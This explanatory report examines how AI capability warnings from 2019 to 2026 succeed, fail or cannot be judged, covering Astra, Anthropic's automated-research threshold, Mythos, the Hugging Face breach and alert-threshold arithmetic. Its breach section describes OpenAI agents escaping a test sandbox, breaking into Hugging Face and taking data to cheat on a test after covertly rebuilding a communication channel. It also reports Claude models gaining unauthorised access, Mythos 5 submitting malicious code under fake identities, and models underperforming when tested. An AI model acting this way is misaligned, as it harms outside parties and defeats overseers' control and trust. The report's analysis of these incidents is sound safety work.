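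OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. One attack ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, its first at that level. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

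For 25 days, OpenAI acted on an alert that might have been false, but which turned out to be right about the model's ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the burden of acting early, which included a two-week pause in part of its training, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI took these steps partly because of the alert and partly because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

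OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards because they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting to confirm it. This amounts to setting a low alert threshold, which the cost-loss rule favours when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they would prevent. Anthropic said its 2025 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but warned that one company might be unable to provide safeguards at higher levels alone.

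#### Anthropic and automated research

Another 2026 alert concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for this capability if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also cross the threshold without such a model if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate (two years' progress in one). Automation must plausibly account for a large part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

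The table shows how the assessment changed during 2026. Most of the later entries come from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares successive versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out is getting harder |
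| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| November 2 | A filing says the company "may imminently meet" the current threshold |
| November 5 | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says the company may plausibly have crossed it by July 15 |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
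| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models |

The last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. But they show how hard it is to say when such an event occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public findings that it already had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI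 research right now*, 2026).

METR had also disagreed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's criticism was of the argument, so the conclusion could still be correct.

Headlines can make the threshold look simpler than it is. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy requires a comparison with the rate expected without much help from AI, not with last year's rate. It also requires a judgement about the cause, because a company can speed up by hiring people or buying more chips.

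Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations, because test results show faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished. The company said in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened, which is like issuing a tornado warning after touchdown. Forecasting the acceleration could avoid this delay, but it makes the alert harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also had most of the best evidence removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers.

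On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

### How a harmless model can set off an alert

Many tests are easier than the real task. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks using known security flaws. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so this score could not show that Astra had reached it. Tests of biological knowledge have the same weakness, because making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill. If a company treats a pass on such a test as proof of the dangerous ability, it will get false alarms.

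A model can also get a high score from memory. If its training material contains the answers to a test, it may repeat them without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. OpenAI worried that this had happened with ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had been disclosed only recently. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, which are the most convincing evidence against a false alarm because the model could not have memorized them.

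Running many tests causes false alarms even if each test is good. Suppose a company gives a harmless model 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger. The chance that none of them does so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the model has a 64% chance of tripping at least one. The company can reduce this by requiring more than one alarming result:

| Alarming results needed for an alert | Chance that a harmless model sets off an alert |
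|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |

If 10 of 100 models are dangerous and the tests always detect them, the one-result rule would produce 10 correct alerts and about 58 false ones, a false alarm ratio of 85%. The three-result rule would cut the false alarms to about seven, but it could miss a model that is dangerous in only one way and gives an alarming result only on the test for that danger. Real tests are not independent. A model that is good at coding will probably do well on several cyberattack tests, so the chance of at least one false result is usually lower than 64%, but a second alarming result adds less evidence than it would if the tests were independent.

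As models improve, a test can stop distinguishing harmless systems from dangerous ones. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can't separate them. Changing the score that triggers an alert doesn't solve this problem, so the company needs a harder test, just as forecasters needed better radar.

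### How a dangerous model can pass

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get good work out of it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. But allowing several attempts can make a large difference when a model succeeds only occasionally. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

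Criminals or foreign governments may also work harder than a company's testers to draw out an ability. Google therefore says its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than its own staff to speed up that research.

Late testing can delay a warning until after the danger has arrived. Anthropic's review also found that one round of tests had been three days late. The delay was trivial by itself, but the company then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Longer intervals allow better tests but leave more time for a dangerous ability to go unnoticed. If a company tests every six months, each round takes two months, and its models cross a threshold at a random time, the warning will come five months later on average.

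*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early mathematical model of such delays. The model tracks the danger posed by AI systems over time and testers' estimate of that danger. Testing can fail because the estimate is biased or because testers notice late that the danger has passed a threshold. In simulations, the two main causes of these failures were uncertainty about how fast abilities grow and competition between AI companies. The results help explain why a company can run sound tests and still warn too late, but they don't measure how often real tests miss a dangerous ability.

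A model may also deliberately do worse when it recognises a test. OpenAI is researching this possibility, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats it as a limitation of its assessment.

Harm can also come from a model that is correctly rated below the threshold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were taking a cyberattack test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model as Critical. The incident depended on the agents' abilities, their behavior and how well OpenAI had contained them, so a test of ability alone would not have given warning of it.

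### Why nobody may know whether an alert was false

Forecasters can check a tornado warning afterwards because taking shelter doesn't affect whether a tornado touches down. AI safeguards, however, are meant to prevent the harm an alert warns about. If a company blocks requests for help with biological weapons and no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the model may never have been able to help. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't show whether the alert was a false alarm.

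A company can sometimes check whether a model has an ability, even if it can't check whether the ability would have led to harm. The experts who tested Astra could see that its attacks worked. Nobody can responsibly run the same kind of test for biological weapons, because it would mean making one with a model's help and checking whether it spreads. This is one reason OpenAI could confirm its alert in less than a month, while Anthropic's question about biology remained unsettled for much longer.

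Companies have also had little reason to find out whether an alert was false. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 required another assessment while the company was strengthening its safeguards, but this was to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards, not to find out whether the new ones were necessary. The alert about Claude Opus 4 therefore can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm.

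Similar models with weaker safeguards can provide some evidence about whether an alert was justified. Google considers what other public models can do, and how often people have misused them, when it decides how much protection a model needs. If a rival model with the same ability had been available without safeguards for a year and nobody had misused it, the alert would look less justified. That evidence would be weak, though, because disasters are rare. Even if the unprotected model created a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first year and a 60% chance of none in ten years.

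Safeguard failures give similar evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time, and it revised its view of the risk from chemical and biological weapons as a result of the gap. If nobody exploited the gap, this could be because the model was less dangerous than Anthropic feared, or because no attacker knew about the gap.

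Researchers can also replay a known incident with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. This method works only after an incident, so researchers can't use it to judge an alert about a harm that has never happened.

A randomised trial would be much more convincing. The weather service could safely run one on the messages it sends after false alarms. But an AI company can't responsibly release a possibly dangerous model without safeguards in a few randomly chosen places, because an attacker who used it there could do harm anywhere.

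## Have warnings about AI already lost credibility through false alarms?

Some prominent critics distrust AI companies' warnings. They mostly object that the companies profit from sounding powerful and keep the evidence to themselves, and false alarms don't seem to be the main reason for their distrust. In two of the best-known cases, OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, which it held back in 2019, while outside tests largely confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos, held back in 2026, was unusually good at hacking. No study seems to have measured whether false alarms about AI make people ignore later warnings.

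### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use such programs to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company didn't estimate how likely any of this was, and said of the limited release that it was "not sure that it is the right decision". The announcement doesn't predict a catastrophe or contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people now remember OpenAI using about GPT-2.

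OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model in November 2019. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it couldn't know of every threat. Its research partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

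This was at most a mild false alarm. The lack of misuse is weak evidence about the full model, because the public had only the smaller versions until November. But other developers had released larger models since August, so by November OpenAI's caution was probably preventing little. Much stronger models have since made fake articles and phishing messages cheap to produce, so OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading, though it was probably too worried about this model.

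Critics objected long before anyone could know how the warning would turn out. VentureBeat reported that some researchers, including François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF left open whether the decision was right, but objected to hints of danger without evidence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that researchers would need precedents for handling high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was setting one.

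### Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such skills to spread before long and wrote that the consequences "could be severe", but gave no probability or date. Anthropic first gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their own software.

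Anthropic claimed that Mythos was unusually capable and that models like it could do great harm without safeguards. The first claim is much easier to check.

#### Was the model as capable as Anthropic said?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023 and received early access to Mythos.

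AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

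In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking skills were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026), Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored about the same. This was often true, but some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos, and others were too easy to show a difference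 between the models.

Anthropic's claim about finding new flaws has weaker support. In May, 21 major organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. Epoch AI notes that the increase could be because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, which paid for a lot of searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much searching.

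Each flaw that Mythos reports is also a small warning that someone can check. The table shows the results of three such checks, from Epoch AI, a May update by Anthropic, and Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Who checked | Reports checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security firms and Anthropic, by May | 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical | 91% were real; 62% were high or critical |
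| Software maintainers, after about five months | Reports in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated | Claude rated 92% high or critical; maintainers rated 51% that way |
| The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library | 5 | 1 was a real security flaw, of low severity |

In the first check, the false alarm ratio was about 9% if any real flaw counts as a hit, but 38% if only a serious flaw does. Mythos was therefore good at finding flaws but tended to exaggerate their severity. Curl is an unusually hard case because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools.

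Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic can withdraw a report much faster than a maintainer can fix a flaw, so these figures don't mean that more than half of the reports were false. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the figures.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics accused of alarmism about Mythos, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question. The tests support a narrower claim than the one in the headlines, namely that Mythos was a large advance in attacking known flaws and perhaps a modest one in finding new ones.

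#### Did the feared harm follow?

Sceptics point out that no wave of disastrous cyberattacks followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 much weaker than the final Mythos Preview at building attacks.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as its new Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release a Mythos-level model. The short gap gives critics a reason to ask whether the danger was as great as Anthropic had suggested. But the release didn't contradict the original warning, because Anthropic had said in April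 that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards.

Fable 5 also doesn't show what would have happened without those safeguards. The warning about harm from Mythos, like the precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4, can't be counted as a hit or a false alarm.

### The Hugging Face breach

The Mythos warning was mainly about people misusing a model. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, OpenAI's agents attacked the company, though nobody had intended them to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises OpenAI's July 21 account. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment that was meant to be isolated, gained wider access and moved between systems. They then took information from Hugging Face that helped them cheat on their hacking test.

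The breach supports the general warning that AI agents might escape human control and attack real systems. It doesn't confirm predictions of catastrophe, because the known damage was far smaller. It also doesn't show that the earlier warnings about particular models were correct.

A few weeks earlier, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, according to *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Because that warning was about tools built for attack, an accident in a safety test only partly confirms it.

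OpenAI had missed an opportunity to prevent the breach. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had been given accidentally impossible tasks and had worked together to exploit flaws and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the breach. OpenAI responded too weakly to a real warning, but there is no evidence that earlier false alarms had made it complacent.

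Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One of these incidents happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that in another case, during a British government test in July, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

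These discoveries are a reason to be cautious about calling a warning false just because nothing seems to have happened. A weak tornado in an unpopulated area can go unrecorded, and so can an AI system's intrusion if nobody checks the logs.

### The cryptography warning

On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), also called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

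The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and gave no probability of an attack. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but urged a faster move to newer cryptographic standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. They also moved up their own switch, which had been planned for several years away, to the first half of 2027.

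The companies very probably did not invent this danger. They found the weaknesses separately, and the NCSC staked its reputation on the discovery being real. But the NCSC did not explain publicly how it had checked the finding, and outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, so they can't tell whether the warning's urgency is justified. If no attack comes, the faster switch may be the reason.

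The warnings were also hard to follow. Two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the newer standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. People could lose confidence after a week like that even if every warning was correct.

### Reasons to suspect the companies

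Critics have a strong case that AI companies stand to gain from sounding alarmed. A claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking also implies that it is very good at programming, which customers will pay for. Two months after withholding Mythos, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 at twice the price of its Opus models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. He also flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

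The companies control most of the evidence and choose when to release it. Outside testers can correct them only if the companies choose to give them access. Some testers have had days instead of weeks to examine a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told the outlet that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side". A tester who depends on a company for access may hesitate to say that the company exaggerated a warning or should have warned sooner.

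One reply is that withholding a product is expensive. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. These costs make it less likely that the warning was only publicity. They don't rule out exaggeration, because the free use probably cost Anthropic less than the list price and introduced the model to some of the world's largest companies.

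A better reply is that organisations with no AI to sell have reached similar conclusions. AISI's tests supported much of what Anthropic said about Mythos, and the NCSC gave its own warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Government agencies have interests too, such as larger budgets, but they don't gain customers when a company's model looks powerful.

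#### Warnings that nobody made

Two public warnings about AI in 2023 called for caution without predicting a disaster by a particular date, though critics sometimes treat such calls as failed predictions. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, did give a date range that year. He estimated that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, which can't be shown to be a false alarm until 2043.

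A low stated probability is also hard to refute. If an expert correctly puts the chance of a disaster within ten years at 10%, ten quiet years are 90% likely. A long series of warnings is a better test. Suppose someone gave 30 warnings about unrelated dangers, each with a stated probability of 10%. If those estimates were correct, the chance that none of the dangers would occur is about 4%, so if none did, people would have good reason to think the estimates were too high.

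This defence has a drawback for those who warn. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 and Anthropic's about Mythos included no probability, so nobody can calculate how often such warnings should come true. A company that says only that the consequences "could be severe" can't easily be proved wrong, but it also can't show over time that its warnings are accurate.

### Distrust of motives and distrust of errors

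No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of false alarms on trust in AI warnings, or establish whether repeated warnings lower concern. A poll that found a fall in trust in AI companies would not be enough to show that false alarms were the cause, because people might distrust the companies over jobs, privacy or their leaders' behaviour.

Chollet and EFF objected to the GPT-2 warning within weeks of the announcement, too soon for it to have proved false. Their distrust came from the company's motives and the lack of evidence, so it wasn't a cry-wolf effect. The lead maintainer of curl, by contrast, judged Mythos by its results and saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools, which is closer to distrust caused by errors.

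The two kinds of distrust need different remedies. Better tests would reduce errors, but they wouldn't reassure someone who thinks the company is advertising. Letting independent experts examine the evidence could help with both. A company may also be more believable when a disclosure embarrasses it, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach did.

An experiment could separate the two causes by telling people about a fictional organisation that issues warnings about AI. Half would read that its past warnings had come true and half that they had not. Within each half, some would learn that the organisation sells AI and others that it doesn't. The researchers could then show everyone a new warning from the organisation and measure how many people acted on it.

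People who maintain open-source software would be a good group to study outside the laboratory, because they receive many AI-generated warnings and can check them. Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers already receive many poor reports written with AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its own reports, most of which were valid, because they needed more time to write fixes. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. That looks more like warning fatigue than a cry-wolf effect, although many of the reports were also recent. Researchers could test for a cry-wolf effect by checking whether maintainers who had received more false reports took longer to fix the next real flaw than others with the same workload.

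## Where should the threshold for an AI capability alert be set?

AI capability alerts need several thresholds, because some responses are far more burdensome than others. Slight evidence can justify calling a meeting of officials, but adding safeguards requires stronger evidence, and halting a model requires stronger evidence still. A company that used one threshold for all three would either tell officials too late or halt many harmless models.

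### Matching the threshold to the response

Under the cost-loss rule, a response is worthwhile when the chance of the event exceeds the response's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Convening officials takes a few people a few hours. A meeting can't stop an attack by itself, so it prevents only the extra harm from reacting late, but that harm is still likely to far outweigh the time spent meeting.

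Since 1959, the United States has used a system called CRITIC to send the president and other top officials urgent intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, the system cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a similar channel for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the one for pausing work.

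*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tests several rules for deciding what a government should prepare for. Mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most of them. But under a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis, it qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. These figures are tentative because the team had rated only 13 of 65 possible capabilities, but they fit the idea that meetings are useful in many crises but rarely enough to stop one.

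Safeguards are more burdensome than meetings because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that the less burdensome a safeguard is, the less evidence of danger a developer needs before adding it. If a quick, easy measure would remove most of a risk, the developer can add it as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible.

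Halting a model is the most disruptive response to an alert, and under some plans a false alarm at one company would stop work at several. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause related work until the first developer had put precautions in place.

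Experts seem less supportive of using capability thresholds to trigger more disruptive responses. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Using capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra safeguards scored 1.21 on average. Using them to decide on release scored 0.79, on shutting down a released system 0.71, and on pausing development 0.50. These scores are consistent with setting different thresholds for different responses, but they don't show where to set them, because the researchers didn't ask how much evidence each response should require.

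### How many false alarms is one disaster worth?

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that people worry too much about crying wolf. She reasons that if losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one real attack. At that limit, responding to all 100 alarms is as bad as losing the flock. Unlike the boy in the fable, who lied, someone who honestly warns of a 1% danger has done nothing wrong if the danger doesn't materialize, as it usually won't. Grace suspects that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they expect to get only one chance to raise the alarm.

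Her arithmetic is the cost-loss rule with a ratio of one in a hundred, and like that rule it leaves out whether people will still respond when the wolf comes. Suppose each false alarm makes 1% of the remaining villagers stop listening. After 99 false alarms, 37% of them will still come. If each false alarm makes 5% stop listening instead, fewer than 1% will come.

The losses from false alarms and missed ones may also fall on different people. A shepherd might lose a hundred times as much to a wolf as to a false alarm, while the benefit of a neighbour's help might be only ten times the trouble of the trip. If the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd is right to call and the neighbour is right to stay at home. With AI the mismatch can run the other way. A company pays most of the cost of halting its model, but the public would bear much of the loss from a disaster, so the company will prefer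 a higher threshold than the public would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar disagreement about which companies need an audit, with people divided over whether to risk burdening safe companies or missing a dangerous one.

Grace's argument is strongest for alerts that trigger a meeting. A government can make answering an alert part of an official's job, but a village can't require neighbours to respond. After ten pointless meetings, officials may attend the eleventh without taking it seriously, but that is a smaller loss than nobody coming. Her argument is weakest for alerts that trigger a halt, because each false alarm is expensive and a company can resist the next one.

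### What other alarms can and can't teach

No one has measured how officials respond to repeated AI alerts, so any lesson from tornadoes, earthquakes or missiles is an analogy.

An AI capability alert would go to a few officials and professionals. The closest comparison is with air traffic controllers, who responded just as well at facilities with more false alerts, so trained officials might also tolerate a fairly high false alarm ratio. But the controllers could see the aircraft on their screens, while an official usually can't check a model's abilities without the company's help. Officials may be more like the laboratory students who depended on a recorded voice and slowed down when it gave false alarms.

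AI alerts are also rare, which should limit warning fatigue, judging by earthquake alerts on the US West Coast. But it also means that one bad alert can make up most of the record. A single false missile alert in Hawaii helped to end the state's missile warning programme. If AI alerts work the same way, the first few could affect trust more than later ones, so a company should have a correction ready before it sends any.

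Students in the experiments also learned at once whether an alarm was true, while officials may wait years to find out whether an AI alert was, or never know. They can't easily learn the false alarm ratio of AI alerts from experience, so they will have to judge each alert by the evidence and the company's reputation. In the road-salting experiment, stating a probability improved decisions more than raising the threshold did. By analogy, a company should say how likely it thinks the danger is, though, unlike a weather forecaster, it can't check such estimates against thousands of past cases.

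Weather services don't profit from tornado warnings, so there is little evidence about how people respond to warnings from an organisation that may profit from them. The closest evidence is the tornado survey in which many people defined a false alarm as a warning given without good cause. By loose analogy, an AI alert that looks like advertising could reduce trust more than an honest error would.

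Finally, the harm from a missed AI danger may be irreversible. In the earthquake simulations, low thresholds worked better for people who could protect themselves easily, and by analogy, AI alerts that call for easy responses should have low thresholds. The analogy doesn't hold for burdensome responses, because a weather service can lower its threshold after a missed tornado, but a sufficiently bad AI disaster might leave no chance to do so.

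That possibility makes the rule hard to use for halting a model. If a disaster would cost 10,000 times as much as a halt, the rule means halting any model with more than a 0.01% chance of causing one. No existing test can show that the chance is lower than that, so the decision would depend almost entirely on a guess about the size of the loss. Other industries set limits on the probability of a disaster. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend setting similar limits for AI and using them to help choose capability thresholds. They don't think the limits should be the sole basis for decisions yet, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a company could produce artificially low ones.

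### Requiring a second test

As with the imaginary cargo scanner, a second test can remove most false alarms before anyone takes an expensive step. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A second test with the same accuracy then examines only the flagged models. The table shows the results.

| Alert requires | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | False alarm ratio | Probability of detection |
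|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarming test | 90 | 95 | 51% | 90% |
| Two alarming tests | 81 | About 5 | About 6% | 81% |

The second test clears about 90 harmless models, but it also clears 9 dangerous ones, so the number of dangerous models missed rises from 10 to 19. About 9% of the models it clears are dangerous. Under the cost-loss rule, a company should call off its response after a clear second test only if the response costs more than about 9% of the loss it would prevent.

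This gives each response its own trigger. The next table uses invented cost-loss ratios of 1% for convening officials, 20% for adding safeguards and 60% for halting the model. A large enough possible loss would lower all three.

| Test results | Chance that the model is dangerous | Convene officials | Add safeguards | Halt the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test clear | 0.6% | No | No | No |
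| First test alarming, second not finished | 49% | Yes | Yes | No |
| First test alarming, second clear | 9% | Yes | No | No |
| Both tests alarming | 94% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The officials would stay informed even if the second test found no sign of danger, because the remaining 9% chance of danger easily justifies a meeting. The company would add safeguards while it waited for that test and could remove them if the test found nothing.

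These figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the model's training data contains the answers to both tests, and that this causes half of the first test's false alarms. The second test would then confirm all of those false alarms, and the final false alarm ratio would be about 38% instead of 6%. If the two tests always made the same mistakes, the second would only delay the decision. A second test is much more useful to a company if it works differently from the first, such as a laboratory trial after a written exam.

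The second test also can't catch a dangerous model that the first one missed, because that model never takes it. The first test may miss a model that hides its abilities or that testers prompt badly. A company could instead give every model both tests and convene officials if either raised an alarm. If the tests were independent, this would catch 99% of dangerous models, and about 65% of alarms would be false, which is tolerable for a meeting but not for a halt.

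Waiting for the second result is also risky. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months. At that rate, the newest models would become about 32% more capable at cybersecurity during a two-month test. Temporary safeguards, like OpenAI's early restrictions on Astra, can reduce the danger in the meantime.

### Intermediate warning levels for biological risk

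A 2026 proposal would keep companies' highest thresholds for biological weapons as red lines and add warning levels below them. It responds to Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. It still added protective measures for both.

The case for the proposal is that honest testers will tend to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the highest threshold. A company can reach that conclusion by pointing to just one missing or uncertain step, whereas to show that the model has crossed the threshold, it would need evidence close to an actual weapon, which nobody can ethically collect.

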